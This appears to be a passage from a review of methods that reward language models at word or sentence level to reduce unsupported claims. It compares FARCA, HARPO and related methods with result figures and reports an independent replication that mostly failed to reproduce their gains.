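Giving each sentence its own advantage lowered the error rate from 4.0% to 2.9%, but the model wrote slightly fewer supported sentences. This is more direct evidence for finer rewards than the comparison of BALTO with GRPO, though it concerns sentences rather than words. The ordinary sentence reward shows that assigning rewards to smaller units doesn't prevent copying by itself. Human annotators confirmed the improvement for another model, Llama-3.1-8B, finding 33.2% of its sentences unsupported before ASC training and 24.8% after.

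### Words against sentences in FARCA

*FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares word-level with sentence-level rewards for a model's reasoning. GPT-4o splits the reasoning into single facts and finds the tokens that express each one. The classifier HHEM-2.1 then gives each fact a score $r$ between −1 and 1.

FARCA also estimates how far to trust each score. It removes the sentence of the evidence most similar to the fact and has the classifier score the fact again. If the score hardly changes, the classifier probably wasn't relying on the evidence, so the fact gets a low weight $w$. The advantage for the fact's tokens is

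$$(1 - w)\,A + w\, r\, |A|,$$

where $A$ is the advantage of the whole response. Suppose $A$ is −1 and a fact in the response has a score of 0.8. With a weight of 0.5, its tokens get −0.1, so the fact escapes most of the penalty. With a weight of 0.9, they get +0.62. FSPO would give a supported sentence the full +1 however doubtful the judgment.

Averaged over four hallucination tests, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored as follows.

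| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| GRPO | 23.2 |
| FSPO | 20.0 |
| FaithRL (Gui and colleagues) | 23.6 |
| FARCA, advantages averaged over each sentence | 24.4 |
| FARCA, all judgments fully trusted | 24.4 |
| FARCA | 25.4 |

The sentence version of FARCA uses the same facts, scores and weights as the full method, so the one-point difference between them measures the benefit of assigning credit to words rather than sentences. Weighting doubtful judgments has about the same benefit. Plain GRPO, which rewards only the answer and its format, achieved about 70% of FARCA's total improvement.

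The result needs some caution because FARCA also scored 63.2% on a set of maths problems, compared with GRPO's 53.2%. These problems came with no evidence to check, so it is unclear why better factual credit should help so much. Perhaps the baselines weren't equally well trained.

### A single number from located errors

*HARPO*, a 2026 method by Yu, Jiang and colleagues, uses a detector that finds the unsupported passages in a text, but gives the whole text a single reward. The reward is 1 if the detector finds no such passages, and otherwise the negative of the share of the text that is unsupported. A 200-character text with 5 unsupported characters would get −0.025, and one with 20 would get −0.1, so the reward depends mostly on whether there are any unsupported passages and less on how long they are. A further reward for good writing applies only if the detector finds no errors.

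With this reward, the share of Qwen3-4B's answers that the detector flagged as hallucinated fell from 3.29% to 1.02% on questions that require several documents. The model's creative writing also improved. HARPO improves the generator even though it discards the location of the errors before training. But Yu and colleagues used the same detector for training and testing, and didn't compare HARPO with a word-level version.

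### Attempts to reproduce the gains

Most evidence on fine-grained rewards comes from the inventors of the methods. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) independently retrained five factuality methods. These included Chen and colleagues' reward for long answers and FactAlign, which trains on labels for single sentences as well as whole answers. They did not include BALTO or FSPO.

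Amatya and colleagues could not fully reproduce any of the five results. When they trained all the methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them in the same way, almost none of the improvements over the untrained model were statistically significant. The exceptions were the improvement from a method that answered requests for biographies with a single sentence and a small gain from the reward of Chen and colleagues. In biographies, 34.3% of FactAlign's claims were supported, compared with 35.1% of the untrained model's, so its sentence labels brought no visible benefit.

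The retraining used less compute than the original work. For the reward of Chen and colleagues, it ran for a tenth of the training steps and updated only a small set of added parameters. The original gains may therefore still be real, even though the retraining didn't reproduce them.

The study also found that the choice of evidence affected the scores more than the choice of method. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results lowered the share of supported claims by about 20 percentage points. Among claims on which two annotators agreed, the automatic checker correctly judged 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A word-level reward based on such a checker would penalize many correct words, and this kind of labelling error did the most damage in BALTO's own tests.
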